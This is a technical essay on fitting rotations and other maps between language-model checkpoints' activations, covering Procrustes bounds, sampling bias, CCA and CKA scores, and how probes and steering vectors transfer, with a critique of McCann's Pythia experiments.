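The proof starts from the n × n table of all dot products, which determines the vectors up to a rotation. The matrix square root of this table is one rotated copy of the vectors. A known inequality bounds the distance between two such square roots in terms of the distance between their tables. Each square root has rank at most d, so their difference has rank at most 2d, which gives the factor √(2d).

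The bound can't be improved in general. If pairs of tokens coincide at A but are at opposite points at B, no rotation can separate them, and Maystre and colleagues show that the error then equals the bound. For 21 pairs of real embedding models, the errors were well below it.

In a wide model, however, the bound is useful only if the dot products match very closely. For two unrelated sets of random unit vectors in 512 dimensions, the dot products within each set are all close to zero, so their root-mean-square difference δ is only about 0.0625. The bound is then 32 × 0.0625 = 2, the average squared distance between unrelated unit vectors. Dot products that differ by only a few hundredths may therefore come from unrelated spaces.

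### How far is R from no rotation?

The usual measure of how far R turns the space is ‖R − I‖, its distance from the identity. R and I each have squared entries that add up to d, so

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R).

The i-th diagonal entry of R is the cosine of the angle between axis i and its image under R. The average of these cosines is tr(R)/d, which equals 1 − ‖R − I‖²/(2d). This average is the same for any set of perpendicular axes, because changing the axes leaves the trace unchanged. In the four-token example, the trace is 1.73, the distance ‖R − I‖ is 0.73 and the average cosine is 0.87, the cosine of 30 degrees.

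The table converts some distances for a model of width 512.

| ‖R − I‖ | Average cosine | Angle with that cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0° |
| 8 | 0.94 | 20° |
| 16 | 0.75 | 41° |
| 24 | 0.44 | 64° |
| 32 | 0 | 90° |
| 45.3 (the maximum) | −1 | 180° |

Average cosine is not linear in distance, so a rotation with half the distance of a random rotation has an average cosine of 0.75, not 0.5. McCann's fitted rotation between steps 3,000 and 143,000 of a Pythia run has a distance of 16.81, so its average cosine is 0.72.

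A random rotation has a distance very close to √(2d), which is 32 for this width. Meckes shows in *Linear functions on the classical matrix groups* that the trace of a random orthogonal d × d matrix almost exactly follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For any event, the probability given by this approximation is off by at most 2√3/(d − 1), or 0.7 percentage points when d = 512. The trace is therefore nearly always between −3 and 3, out of a possible range of −512 to 512, which puts the distance nearly always between 31.9 and 32.1.

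A distance of 32 doesn't show that R is random, though. A highly regular R that turned the space by exactly 90 degrees in each of 256 perpendicular planes would also have a trace of 0 and a distance of exactly 32. To test for randomness, McCann compared the full set of rotation angles in each R with those of random matrices. For separately trained Pythia models, the two sets were statistically indistinguishable.

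### Directions the activations don't use

Even a test of all the angles can mislead if the activations don't vary in every direction. When some singular values of M are zero, the matching columns of U and V are arbitrary, and so is that part of R, because any choice fits the data equally well. When the values are tiny but not zero, noise determines that part of R. Some singular values are always zero when there are too few tokens. After centring, 100 tokens span at most 99 dimensions, so in a model of width 512 at least 413 dimensions of R are undetermined.

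Suppose R is the identity on r dimensions and a random rotation on the rest. Its trace is about r, and ‖R − I‖ is about √(2(d − r)). With d = 512 and r = 50, this distance is about 30.4, or 95% of the distance for a fully random rotation. But if those 50 dimensions hold all the variance, R doesn't move the activations at all.

In one of McCann's own results, most of the distance between R and the identity may come from directions that the activations never use. McCann trained a two-layer transformer of width 64 to track nested brackets and compared its checkpoints at steps 30,000 and 58,000. ‖R − I‖ was 10.4 at the input to the first layer, close to the 11.3 of a random rotation, and fell to about 3 at the last sites. McCann concludes that the drift is concentrated at the input. But this input is the sum of a token embedding and a six-number position code, and only nine of the tokens are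 meaningful, so the activations should span at most 15 of the 64 dimensions. A rotation that left those 15 unchanged and was random on the other 49 would already have a distance of about √98, or 9.9. The sparse autoencoders also still worked without any rotation, with an explained variance of at least 0.90 at every site.

A safer measure compares X_A R with X_A. The quantity 1 − ‖X_A R − X_A‖²/(2‖X_A‖²) is also an average cosine, but it averages over the activation vectors, weighted by their squared lengths, so unused directions don't affect it. Fitting R separately on two halves of the data provides another check, because parts of R that differ between the halves are not well determined.

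### Too few tokens

A rotation of a 512-dimensional space has 130,816 free parameters, enough to fit coincidences in a small sample. When there are no more tokens than dimensions, a rotation can map any set of perpendicular vectors of equal length exactly onto any other such set, so unrelated data can appear to match perfectly.

Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples*, calculated the size of this effect for two unrelated networks. When d is large and n is much larger, the estimated squared distance per dimension is too small by (16/3π)√(d/n), in units of the variance of one coordinate. The table shows the resulting explained variance on the tokens used for fitting, assuming both networks have equal variance in every direction.

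| Tokens per dimension (n/d) | Rotation alone | Rotation and scale factor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −46% | 7% |
| 100 | −83% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | −95% | 0.07% |

The negative scores are correct, because a plain rotation can't shrink its predictions towards the mean. With unrelated data of equal variance, it makes twice the squared error of always predicting the mean, which is an explained variance of −100%. On new tokens it would score −100% however large the fitting sample. The scaled rotation fitted with 10 tokens per dimension would score 7% on the fitting tokens and −7% on new ones. Scoring a map on new data avoids overstating its fit, but doesn't improve an R fitted on too small a sample.

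The number of tokens needed depends on the accuracy required. Pospisil and colleagues prove that the error shrinks with the square root of the number of tokens, so halving it takes four times as many. Doubling the width requires at least twice as many tokens in their worst example, and never more than about four times as many. They also offer a less biased but noisier estimator, which did worse than the ordinary one on recordings from mouse brains when the true similarity was 1. With language models, running more text is usually simpler than using this estimator.

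Real activations concentrate their variance in fewer than d directions, which changes the bias. When Pospisil and colleagues compared two image classifiers, the bias depended on how quickly the variance fell from one direction to the next. Tokens from the same text also resemble each other, so they provide less information than the same number of independent samples. Maystre and colleagues found that search performance stopped improving after about 10,000 documents, for models with a few hundred to about a thousand dimensions. That figure is a useful guide for similar spaces, but a search can succeed even when R is inaccurate in the low-variance directions.

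### A few huge coordinates

Squared error gives most weight to the coordinates that vary most. In models trained with Adam, a few coordinates of the residual stream are far larger than the rest, and they can determine both the fit and its score.

Suppose one coordinate out of 512 has a standard deviation of 50 and the others have a standard deviation of 1. That coordinate accounts for 2,500 of the total variance of 3,011. A map that left it in place and scrambled the other 511 at random would lose nearly all the model's information but still explain 66% of the variance. Scoring the two groups separately exposes the loss, because the large coordinate scores 100% and the others together score −100%.

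A few tokens with unusually long vectors cause the same problem. One can easily reduce their influence by multiplying their rows in both matrices by a small weight before fitting. Giving coordinates different weights is harder, since R mixes them before the weights apply. Crosilla describes an algorithm that handles this by improving R over repeated passes. Dividing every coordinate by its standard deviation is not an equivalent shortcut, because a rotation between the rescaled spaces generally stretches the original ones and so is no longer a symmetry of the model.

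### Which baselines does a fit need?

The simplest baseline is the identity map, which shows how much the rotation was needed. In the four-token example, the fitted rotation scores 87.5%, but the identity already scores 67%. A low score for the identity and a high score for R is evidence that the coordinates have turned. If both scores are high, the space has mostly stayed where it was, regardless of the value of ‖R − I‖.

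Another baseline is to shuffle the rows of X_B, so that each token's vector at A is paired with some other token's vector at B, and then fit R again. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) recommend repeating the shuffle many times. If k of K shuffles score at least as high as the true pairing, the p-value is (1 + k)/(K + 1). In the four-token example, 8 of the 24 possible pairings, including the true one, score 87.5%, and the other 16 score 17%. The true pairing's score is therefore no evidence that the tokens' vectors at A and B correspond.

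Shuffling matters most when comparing models of different sizes. Gröger and colleagues show that the scores of unrelated spaces rise with d/n, for Procrustes and other common measures, so wider models look more alike. Choosing the best-matching pair of layers inflates the score further, because a deeper model offers more pairs. Correcting for this requires repeating the same search on every shuffle. With this correction, Gröger and colleagues found much less evidence from global similarity measures that larger networks converge on the same representation, though agreement about which inputs are neighbours remained. Two checkpoints have the same width and matching layers, so it's better to choose the layer in advance than to search for the best one.

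Two checkpoints of one run can easily score better than the shuffles. Both receive the same tokens, and even an untrained transformer gives each token its own embedding, so some structure will match without any learning. Fitting a map from an untrained network's activations to X_B measures how much of the score comes from the input and the architecture alone. This baseline is especially important for affine maps, because if the sample contains only a few hundred distinct tokens, an affine map can send their random embeddings to almost any set of targets.

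A test that uses R also needs its own baseline. McCann measured how well a sparse autoencoder trained on one bracket-tracking model reconstructed another's activations after a rotation, and found an explained variance between 0.976 and 0.990. But it was still between 0.94 and 0.98 on random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations. A rotation that matched only the overall shapes of the two sets of activations, and not individual tokens, might therefore score almost as well.

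Finally, the score should come from held-out inputs, preferably whole texts, because neighbouring tokens in a text are too similar to count as new data. The held-out set should also include the kind of input the map is meant for. If a researcher fits R on ordinary web text and uses it to carry over a probe for harmful requests, the activations in the fitting data may barely vary along the relevant direction. R could then be nearly arbitrary in that direction and still score well on more web text.

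## Which differences does each kind of map hide?

A map fitted between two checkpoints absorbs some of their differences, and only the rest appear as error. The kind of map determines which differences are hidden. For example, if training only doubles the length of every activation vector, a rotation leaves a large error, but adding a scale factor removes it.

### From reordering to bending

Klabunde and colleagues arrange the common kinds of map in a hierarchy, in which the more general kinds include the more restricted ones. The table applies this hierarchy to two checkpoints. It assumes that both sets of activations have been centered to mean zero, so every map in it also hides any difference between their original means.

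| Map from A to B | Changes it hides | Changes it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | coordinates swap places | everything else, including a turn of the axes |
| Rotation | the whole space turns | growth, stretching, new angles between features |
| Scaled rotation | the space turns and grows or shrinks uniformly | stretching along some directions only |
| Affine map | directions stretch, shear or disappear | information that is new at B, bending |
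| Whitening, then rotation | directions stretch or shear, but none disappears | directions found at only one checkpoint, bending |
| Nonlinear map | the space bends, or B computes something new from what A already held | information that A lacked altogether |

A permutation pairs each coordinate at A with one coordinate at B. It suits feed-forward neurons, whose order is arbitrary, and any space whose axes have fixed meanings. Klabunde and colleagues mention word vectors whose axes run between opposites such as "bright" and "dark", where a rotation would mix the scales.

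A rotation preserves every distance and angle, so any remaining error means the cloud of activations has changed shape or size. A scaled rotation also hides changes in overall size. Apart from the shift of the mean, scaled rotations match the symmetry of a transformer with normalisation. If the same scaled rotation fits perfectly at every layer, adjusting the weights can undo the change exactly. This isn't guaranteed for changes that only the more flexible maps can fit.

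Suppose the feature for French text becomes ten times as strong between checkpoints A and B while all other features stay the same. An affine map fits this change perfectly, so the fit doesn't reveal it. But each layer divides the residual stream by its length before using it, so on French text the stronger feature makes all the others smaller in the layer's input, and the model may behave differently as a result.

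An affine map can also hide a loss of information. Suppose four tokens have activations (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) at A, and B keeps the first coordinate but sets the second to zero. The map from A to B explains 100% of the variance, because it can delete the second coordinate too. The map from B to A explains only 80%, because the last two tokens have the same activation at B. Fitting affine maps in both directions therefore helps separate information that training removed from information it added.

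Nonlinear maps can hide a computation that the later checkpoint has learned, because they can perform it themselves. Suppose A stores two facts about each token as a and b, each either 1 or −1, and B has learned to compute their product ab, which is 1 when they agree and −1 when they don't. If all four combinations are equally common, an affine map from A explains none of the variance in ab. A network with two hidden neurons fits ab perfectly by computing ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(−a − b) − 1, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

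*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) describes the extreme case. Mutual information, which measures how much one variable tells you about another, stays the same under any invertible map, linear or not. If every layer of a network is invertible, the mutual information between any two layers equals the entropy of the input. It would therefore not distinguish the first layer from the last, or the network before training from the network after.

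Fitting several maps to the same tokens helps separate turning from stretching. The gain in fit from using a rotation instead of no map measures how much the space has turned, and the further gain from replacing a scaled rotation with an affine map measures how much it has stretched. In the earlier example, where training doubled one axis and turned the space by 30 degrees, these gains were about 20 and 10 percentage points. The second gain can be negative on held-out tokens because the affine map can overfit.

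### Whitening before rotating

Whitening replaces X with X(XᵀX)^(−1/2), which rescales the activations so that they have the same variance in every direction. Whitening both checkpoints' activations and then finding the best rotation between them is equivalent to canonical correlation analysis (CCA). The singular values from the Procrustes method are then the canonical correlations, d numbers between 0 and 1. The first is the highest correlation between any direction at A and any direction at B. Each later one is the highest correlation among directions uncorrelated with those already chosen. The overall score is usually their average or the average of their squares.

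Whitening removes all stretching. In the 30-degree example, both clouds become squares of the same size, a rotation matches them perfectly, and both canonical correlations equal 1.

Raghu and colleagues, who used a form of CCA to compare layers during training, argued that a similarity measure should ignore any invertible linear change to a layer's activations, because the next layer can undo it. Kornblith and colleagues objected that these changes affect training. In a linear model, gradient descent learns first along the directions in which the inputs vary most, so stretching the inputs changes what the model learns. Networks that start from different random weights also tend to share their highest-variance directions, and CCA discards this information.

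CCA gives a direction with almost no variance as much weight as the direction with the most. SVCCA, the version Raghu and colleagues used, reduces this problem by first dropping the smallest directions, usually those that together hold 1% of the variance. Klabunde and colleagues describe another compromise, partial whitening, which multiplies the activations by αI + (1 − α)C^(−1/2), where C is their covariance matrix. An α of 1 leaves the activations unchanged, and an α of 0 whitens them fully.

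### When every comparison gets the same score

Some scores, such as CCA, stay the same when you multiply the activations by an invertible matrix. Kornblith and colleagues proved that no such score can distinguish one set of activations from another if the width d is at least the number of inputs n.

To prove this, let X be the n × d matrix of activations for n tokens at checkpoint A, and let Y be any other n × d matrix. Suppose the rows of each matrix are linearly independent, as they almost always are when d is at least n.

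1. Add d − n rows to X to make a square invertible matrix X′, and do the same with Y to make Y′.
2. Let T be the inverse of X′ multiplied by Y′. Then X′T = Y′, and looking at only the first n rows gives XT = Y.
3. T is invertible, so the score between X and checkpoint B must equal the score between XT and B.
4. XT is Y. The score between Y and B is therefore the same as the score between X and B, whatever Y contains.

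For example, suppose there are two tokens, the width is 2, and the activations at A are (1, 0) and (0, 1). For any two independent vectors, the matrix with those vectors as its rows maps A's activations exactly onto them. A trained checkpoint, an untrained one and random noise would therefore all get the same score as targets.

A few pages of text contain more tokens than most models have dimensions, so the exact limit is easy to avoid with language models. But the problem fades only gradually as the number of tokens, n, grows. For two unrelated sets of activations of width d, the average squared canonical correlation is about d/n. At width 512, that is about 0.5 with 1,024 tokens and 0.1 with 5,120. An affine map fitted to unrelated activations also explains about d/n of the variance in the data it was fitted to.

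### Comparing without a map

The Procrustes distance is the square root of the squared error that remains after the best rotation. Rotating either checkpoint's activations doesn't change the distance, but shifting or rescaling them does, unless you first subtract the means and scale both activation matrices to the same Frobenius norm. It is also a true distance, so in a series of checkpoints, the distance from the first to the last can't exceed the sum of the distances between consecutive checkpoints.

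Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for comparing networks, needs no map at all. Its standard, linear version works as follows.

1. Subtract the mean activation vector at each checkpoint.
2. For each checkpoint, make an n × n table of the dot products between every pair of tokens.
3. Treat the two tables as long vectors and take the cosine of the angle between them.

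Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) computes the dot products between a checkpoint's centered activations on different inputs, then compares two checkpoints by the cosine of the angle between their matrices of dot products. The score is between 0 and 1. Rotating the activations doesn't change their dot products, and rescaling them all by the same factor doesn't change the angle, so CKA hides the same changes as a scaled rotation. It is sensitive to stretching some directions more than others.

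CKA uses the same singular values as the Procrustes method, the σ₁, ..., σ_d of X_AᵀX_B. The explained variance of a scaled rotation is (σ₁ + ... + σ_d)² / (‖X_A‖²‖X_B‖²), while CKA is (σ₁² + ... + σ_d²) / (‖X_AᵀX_A‖ ‖X_BᵀX_B‖). Squaring each singular value before adding gives the largest ones much more weight. In the 30-degree example, the singular values are 8 and 4, and CKA is 80/93.3, or 0.86.

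The difference matters a lot for residual streams with outlier coordinates. In the earlier example, one of the stream's 512 coordinates has a standard deviation of 50 and the rest have 1. The table shows the scores for this stream, with plenty of tokens, when only part of it matches between checkpoints and the rest is unrelated.

| What matches | Affine map | Scaled rotation | CKA | Average canonical correlation |
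|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the large coordinate | 83% | 69% | 0.9999 | 0.002 |
| Only the other 511 | 17% | 3% | 0.0001 | 0.998 |

CKA depends almost entirely on the high-variance outlier, while CCA is almost unaffected by it. A CKA of 0.99 between two checkpoints is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the variance is distributed.

A single token can have a similar effect. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* formally analyzes CKA's sensitivity to a large class of simple transformations. Suppose the activations of 10,000 tokens have variance 1 in each of 512 dimensions, and the only change between checkpoints is that one token moves to about 44 times the typical distance from the mean. CKA falls from 1 to about 0.2, but a scaled rotation would still explain about 84% of the variance.

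### Which score finds the right layer?

Kornblith and colleagues tested the scores on a task with a known answer. They trained ten image classifiers with the same architecture from different random starts, then looked for the layer in one network most similar to each layer in another. The best match should be the layer in the same position. That layer scored highest 99.3% of the time with CKA, 45.4% with the explained variance of a linear map, and 1.4% with the average canonical correlation.

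This result has given CCA a worse reputation than it deserves for language models. In the same paper, Kornblith and colleagues also ran the test on ten translation transformers, using 75,804 tokens. In the residual stream, the average squared canonical correlation identified the right sublayer 95.2% of the time, compared with 73.6% for linear CKA and 36.9% for a linear map. CCA's earlier failure was probably due in large part to image classifiers having layers with more neurons than there were images to compare.

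In the transformers, the gains after normalisation scale features differently for attention and feed-forward sublayers. CKA detected this difference in the activations after the gains, but CCA missed it. CCA gave identical values before and after the gains because it is unaffected by invertible linear maps, which include multiplying each coordinate by a nonzero constant. If training between two checkpoints changed only those gains, CCA would not detect the change.

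None of these scores can move a probe or a steering vector from one checkpoint to another. For that, researchers need the map itself.

### A smaller error but worse matches

Measurements from language models show the drawbacks of more flexible maps. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) compared models that had each learned a single language. For 36 pairs of languages, they used about 5,000 translated sentences, fitting maps between the models' activations on four fifths of them and testing on the rest. They mapped each test sentence's vector from one model to the other and checked whether the nearest vector by angle belonged to the sentence's translation.

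| Map | Squared error | Correct translation is nearest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.258 | 0.2% |
| Rotation | 0.689 | 88.7% |
| Affine | 0.439 | 81.4% |
| Network with one hidden layer | 0.456 | 80.9% |

The affine map has a 36% lower error than the rotation but finds fewer translations. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because retrieval depends on angles. A rotation preserves all the angles in the source space, while an affine map can distort them to reduce the error.

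Some of that reduction comes from shrinking the predictions toward the mean, which adds no information about the sentence. If a direction has variance 1 in both models and a correlation of r between them, copying the value across, as a rotation does, gives an average squared error of 2 − 2r. Multiplying the value by r first, as the best linear map does, gives 1 − r². With r = 0.5, the error falls from 1 to 0.75.

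The rotation raised retrieval from almost nothing to 88.7%, but CKA stayed at 0.713 because it is invariant to rotation. A high CKA means that a rotation could align much of the two spaces, but directions from one space may be useless in the other until someone fits that rotation.

The rotation also did better than the affine map when Zhou and colleagues transplanted activations from one model into another. They ran the English model on a prompt about one country's capital, rotated its activations at the country's name, and inserted them into another model's prompt about a different country. In the German model, this raised the probability of the transplanted country's capital in 85% of cases, compared with 98% when the activations came from the German model itself. Random activations raised it about half the time, and unrotated English activations less often. Across the five target languages,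 the rotation succeeded in 66% to 85% of cases. These rates are somewhat inflated because Zhou and colleagues chose the best starting layer for each language.

The models in this study differ far more than two checkpoints of one run do, and the retrieval test used sentence averages, which smooth out much of the variation between tokens. For checkpoints, the map with the lowest error is not necessarily the best one for transferring directions between them.

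### Two rules for carrying a direction

A direction can be a displacement added to the model's activations, such as a steering vector, or a reading that assigns each activation a score, such as a probe. Under a general linear map, the two transform by different rules.

The fitted map from A to B is x_B ≈ x_A M + c, and the fitted map back is x_A ≈ x_B N + c′. Adding a steering vector v at A changes the mapped activation from x_A M + c to (x_A + v)M + c. The constant c cancels in the difference, so the steering vector v maps to vM at B.

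A probe w gives the score w·x_A. At checkpoint B only x_B is available, so substitute the reverse map:

w·x_A ≈ w·(x_B N + c′) = (wNᵀ)·x_B + w·c′.

The new probe is wNᵀ, the original probe multiplied by the transpose of the reverse map's matrix. The constant w·c′ shifts every score equally, so it affects the threshold but not the ranking. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used both rules to move directions between models of different sizes.

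A stretch in two dimensions shows why one rule isn't enough. Suppose training moves each point (x, y) to (x, 2y), and let (1, 1) be both the steering vector and the probe at A.

| Direction at A | Carried forward through M | Carried through the transpose of N |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector (1, 1) | (1, 2), correct | (1, 0.5), wrong |
| Probe (1, 1) | (1, 2), wrong | (1, 0.5), correct |

One token is at (3, 4) at A and (3, 8) at B. Steering at A moves it to (4, 5), which corresponds to (4, 10) at B, so the displacement at B has to be (1, 2). The probe's score at A is 3 + 4 = 7. At B, probe weights of (1, 0.5) also give 3 + 4 = 7, while (1, 2) gives 3 + 16 = 19.

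Changing the threshold would not fix the wrong probe, because it also puts tokens in the wrong order. At checkpoint A, the original probe scores the token at (6, 0) as 6 and the token at (1, 4) as 5. At checkpoint B, these tokens are at (6, 0) and (1, 8), and the wrong probe, (1, 2), scores them 6 and 17. The two carried directions are 37 degrees apart here. With a tenfold stretch, they would be 79 degrees apart, almost perpendicular.

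Under a rotation, probes and steering vectors follow the same rule. The inverse of a rotation R is its transpose, so N = Rᵀ and the probe rule wNᵀ becomes wR, which is also the rule for steering vectors. For example, if the space turns by 90 degrees, (1, 1) becomes (−1, 1) whether it is a probe or a steering vector. Under a scaled rotation, the two rules still give the same direction but different lengths. If activations double in size, the steering vector must double and the probe must halve.

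Recomputing the directions at B gives the same answers. The steering vector is again the difference between the two groups' means. Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard probe, adjusts that difference for the spread within each group. When the coordinates are uncorrelated, it divides each coordinate of the difference by that coordinate's variance. Suppose both groups have variance 1 in each coordinate at A and their means differ by (1, 1), so the steering vector and the probe are both (1, 1). After the stretch, the means differ by (1, 2) and the second coordinate has variance 4, so the new steering vector is (1, 2) and the new probe is (1, 2/4) = (1, 0.5).

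In practice, fitting N separately is safer than inverting M. If a direction has variance 1 at both checkpoints but a correlation of only 0.1 between them, a least-squares fit multiplies it by 0.1 whichever checkpoint it maps from. Inverting the forward fit would instead multiply it by 10, and this nearly unrelated direction could then dominate the probe. Chen and colleagues fitted both maps together, with a penalty when mapping an activation to the other checkpoint and back did not recover the original.

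A sparse autoencoder needs both rules. Its encoder computes feature strengths from an activation vector, so each encoder direction transforms like a probe. Its decoder adds feature directions together, so each decoder direction transforms like a steering vector. If the map is a rotation R, the same R works for both the encoder and the decoder.

### How well do carried directions work?

When Chen and colleagues moved sparse autoencoders from a smaller model to a larger one without retraining them, explained variance fell from 83% to 48% between two Pythia models and from 79% to 58% between two Gemma 2 models. One reason is that an autoencoder from a narrower model can represent only some of a wider model's dimensions. Checkpoints from the same training run have the same width, so this limit does not apply to them.

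The same study transferred steering vectors between models to make them respond in a particular language. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma answered in German 81% of the time with its own vector and 79% with one from the 9-billion-parameter model. For Hungarian, the figures were 72% and 6%. Chen and colleagues fitted the map on web text, and vectors for languages more common in that text tended to transfer better. A map may transfer a direction badly if the text used to fit it rarely activates that direction, though the two models may also have represented the rarer languages differently.

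The target model's own vector isn't necessarily the best one. The larger model responded in French 69% of the time with the smaller model's vector, but only 9% of the time with its own.

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker compared how well probes and steering vectors work after being transferred between models. They used Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, fitted affine maps between them on Wikipedia text, and used the maps to transfer truthfulness and sentiment directions. Transferring each concept both ways between every pair of models gave 12 cases. They scored probes by how far the AUC exceeded 0.5, the value for guessing, and compared steering vectors at strengths that changed predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

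Carried probes kept 81% to 91% of the performance of the target model's own probes. Carried steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the target's own vectors, and in 11 of the 12 pairs they kept less than the probes did. Each pair consists of two different models, not two checkpoints of one run, so the percentages could be quite different for checkpoints.

The gap between probes and steering vectors is also less certain than it looks. AUC can't exceed 1, so a strong probe can lose much of its separation between the groups before its AUC falls far. The probes kept 65% to 79% of that separation, and steering kept a smaller share of its effect in only 9 of the 12 pairs. The maps also explained just 13% to 47% of the variance on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment, compared with 48% to 70% on ordinary text, so some of the lost steering effect may come from poor maps. Nine of the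 12 pairs were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker set in advance.

Using the correct rule made a much clearer difference. Probes carried into Gemma kept 86% to 91% of their performance with the probe rule. With the steering rule they kept at most 17%, and one did worse than guessing. Steering vectors carried from Gemma kept 62% to 81% of their effect with the steering rule, but only −13% to 7% with the probe rule. A negative figure means the vectors pushed the model the wrong way.

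A Procrustes rotation, which needs only one rule, carried probes about as well as the affine maps in 10 of the 12 pairs. It did worse in the two pairs that carried sentiment into Gemma, keeping 57% and 76% where the affine maps kept 86% and 91%. Sadeghi and Becker did not use the rotation for steering, so their results don't show whether it would have preserved more of the steering effect.

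## How far do activation spaces turn during training?

McCann made the most detailed measurement of a rotation between two pretraining checkpoints, using one layer of one 70-million-parameter Pythia model. McCann repeated the test on separately trained Pythia models and on the small bracket-tracking transformers. The table shows how well a sparse autoencoder trained on one model or checkpoint reconstructed another's activations, and how far the fitted rotation R was from the identity.

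| Pair | Explained variance, no map | Explained variance after rotation | ‖R − I‖ | ‖R − I‖ if R were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, steps 3,000 and 143,000, layer 3 | −0.86 | 0.73 | 16.81 | 32.0 |
| Pythia, separately trained, seven sites | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| Bracket model, steps 30,000 and 58,000, seven sites | 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.98 to 0.999 | 2.9 to 10.4 | 11.3 |
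| Bracket models, separately trained | −1.53 to −0.58 | 0.97 to 0.99 | 10.8 to 11.3 | 11.3 |

For the first pair, even with the rotation, the autoencoder scored below the 0.907 it had reached on its own checkpoint. Rotation worked better between finished Pythia models trained from different random weights. By this measure, the ends of two different runs are more alike than the beginning and end of one run. This is plausible because step 3,000 comes so early in training.

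### What a distance of 16.81 means

As calculated earlier, the distance of 16.81 corresponds to an average cosine of 0.72, or an angle of about 44 degrees. McCann divides this distance by 32.0 and concludes that drift within a run covers about half the volume of rotations that separates different runs. But the ratio compares distances, and half the distance covers far less than half the volume. The rotations of a 512-dimensional space form a space of 130,816 dimensions. If that space were flat, halving a ball's radius would divide its volume by 2 to the power of 130,816. The space is curved, so the exact factor is different, but almost no rotations lie within 16.81 of the identity. A random rotation that close would need a trace of about 371 or more, and random traces are nearly always between −3 and 3. The later checkpoint has therefore kept much more of the earlier one's orientation than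 "half" suggests.

The average also doesn't show how the turning is distributed. R could turn every direction by 44 degrees, or leave 371 directions unchanged and scramble 141 along which the activations hardly vary. McCann reports only the distance for the checkpoint pair, not the full set of angles.

The autoencoder's failure shows that the directions the model does use had changed somehow, but rotation may not be the only cause. McCann's fitting method also subtracts each set's mean. If the mean activation moved between the checkpoints, the autoencoder received badly centred vectors in the test without a map, and correcting the mean alone would have repaired part of the damage. If the overall size of the activations changed, a plain rotation couldn't correct it, so adding a scale factor might raise the score of 0.73.

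The bracket model is weaker evidence for drift, because unused directions could account for nearly all of the distance of 10.4 at its input. The distance falls to about 3 at the last sites. McCann attributes this to the output weights damping the drift, but unused directions could also explain it. Scrambling only four or five of the 64 dimensions would give a distance of 3, so the same pattern would appear if nothing had turned and the later sites used more dimensions.

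McCann calls the Pythia checkpoint result "a single data point" and says that a curve across steps, layers and seeds would make it much stronger. The result also leaves out the start of training. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) compared the middle-layer activations of many Pythia-1B checkpoints by average cosine similarity, without fitting a map. They found a major shift between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, or roughly steps 60 to 2,000, while accuracy on a grammar test rose from near chance to over 90%. If the smaller model developed at a similar pace, McCann's first checkpoint came after this shift. In OLMo-1B, another open model, they also found that activations kept changing substantially between 33 billion and 3 trillion tokens, though accuracy mostly stayed the same.

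### Is the rotation between separate runs really random?

The angles of McCann's rotations between separately trained Pythia models looked random, roughly as expected, since random starting weights have no preferred orientation. But the angles can't show that the axes are arbitrary. For example, a matrix that moves every coordinate one place along, and the last to the first, has evenly spaced angles and a distance of exactly 32, yet it turns every axis into another axis.

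McCann separately ruled out this kind of reordering. The permutation closest to each R was at a distance of about 29.6, no closer than for a random matrix. This result is compatible with the slight preference for particular axes that de Varda and colleagues found in Pythia models.

Another of McCann's measurements is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. McCann trained an autoencoder on each Pythia model and matched every decoder direction with its counterpart in another model's autoencoder. At the intermediate layers, the average cosine between matches was 0.91 to 0.93. A random rotation should have turned the decoder directions too, and the best match for a direction among 4,096 random ones in 512 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.16.

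McCann's explanation is that the decoders match while the encoders use a rotated frame, but an autoencoder's encoder and decoder work in the same coordinates. Perhaps the autoencoders all started from the same random weights, and many of their decoder directions hardly changed during training. The high cosines would then come from the autoencoders' shared initialisation rather than from the language models. Training the autoencoders from different random weights would test this.

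### Good reconstruction without matching features

The rotated autoencoder's high scores are not enough to show that two models share features. In the bracket models, an autoencoder did almost as well on matched random noise. It had eight features for every dimension of the stream, so it could probably rebuild almost any vector of roughly the right size and shape.

A stricter test is whether each feature fires on the same tokens in both models. McCann ran the same text through two models, encoded both sets of activations with one model's autoencoder, and correlated each feature's strengths across the two sets.

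| Models | Without rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket models with shared input and output weights | 0.03 to 0.51 | 0.27 to 0.74 |
| Pythia models, separately trained | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The ranges cover different sites in the residual stream. The rotation clearly helps, and matching only the overall shape of the activations wouldn't produce these correlations, because the test compares the models on the same tokens. But a correlation of 0.44 means a feature's strength in one model accounts for only about 19% of its variation in the other. Depending on the site, 15% to 51% of the Pythia features had a correlation above 0.5. McCann concludes that rotation accounts for most of the difference between models and leaves "a small residual", but that seems too strong for Pythia.

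A map can reconstruct activations well even when firing patterns differ, because features overlap. Suppose two features point 20 degrees apart, and only the one closer to the activation vector fires. A vector between them, 5 degrees from the first, activates the first. If a mapping error turns the vector 10 degrees towards the second, the second fires instead, even though the squared error is only 3% of the vector's squared length. Low correlations could therefore come from small mapping errors as well as from real differences between the models.

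McCann tested whether features fire on the same tokens only when comparing separate models. For steps 3,000 and 143,000, there is a reconstruction score but no such test. Running it would take little compute and would be more informative than another reconstruction score.

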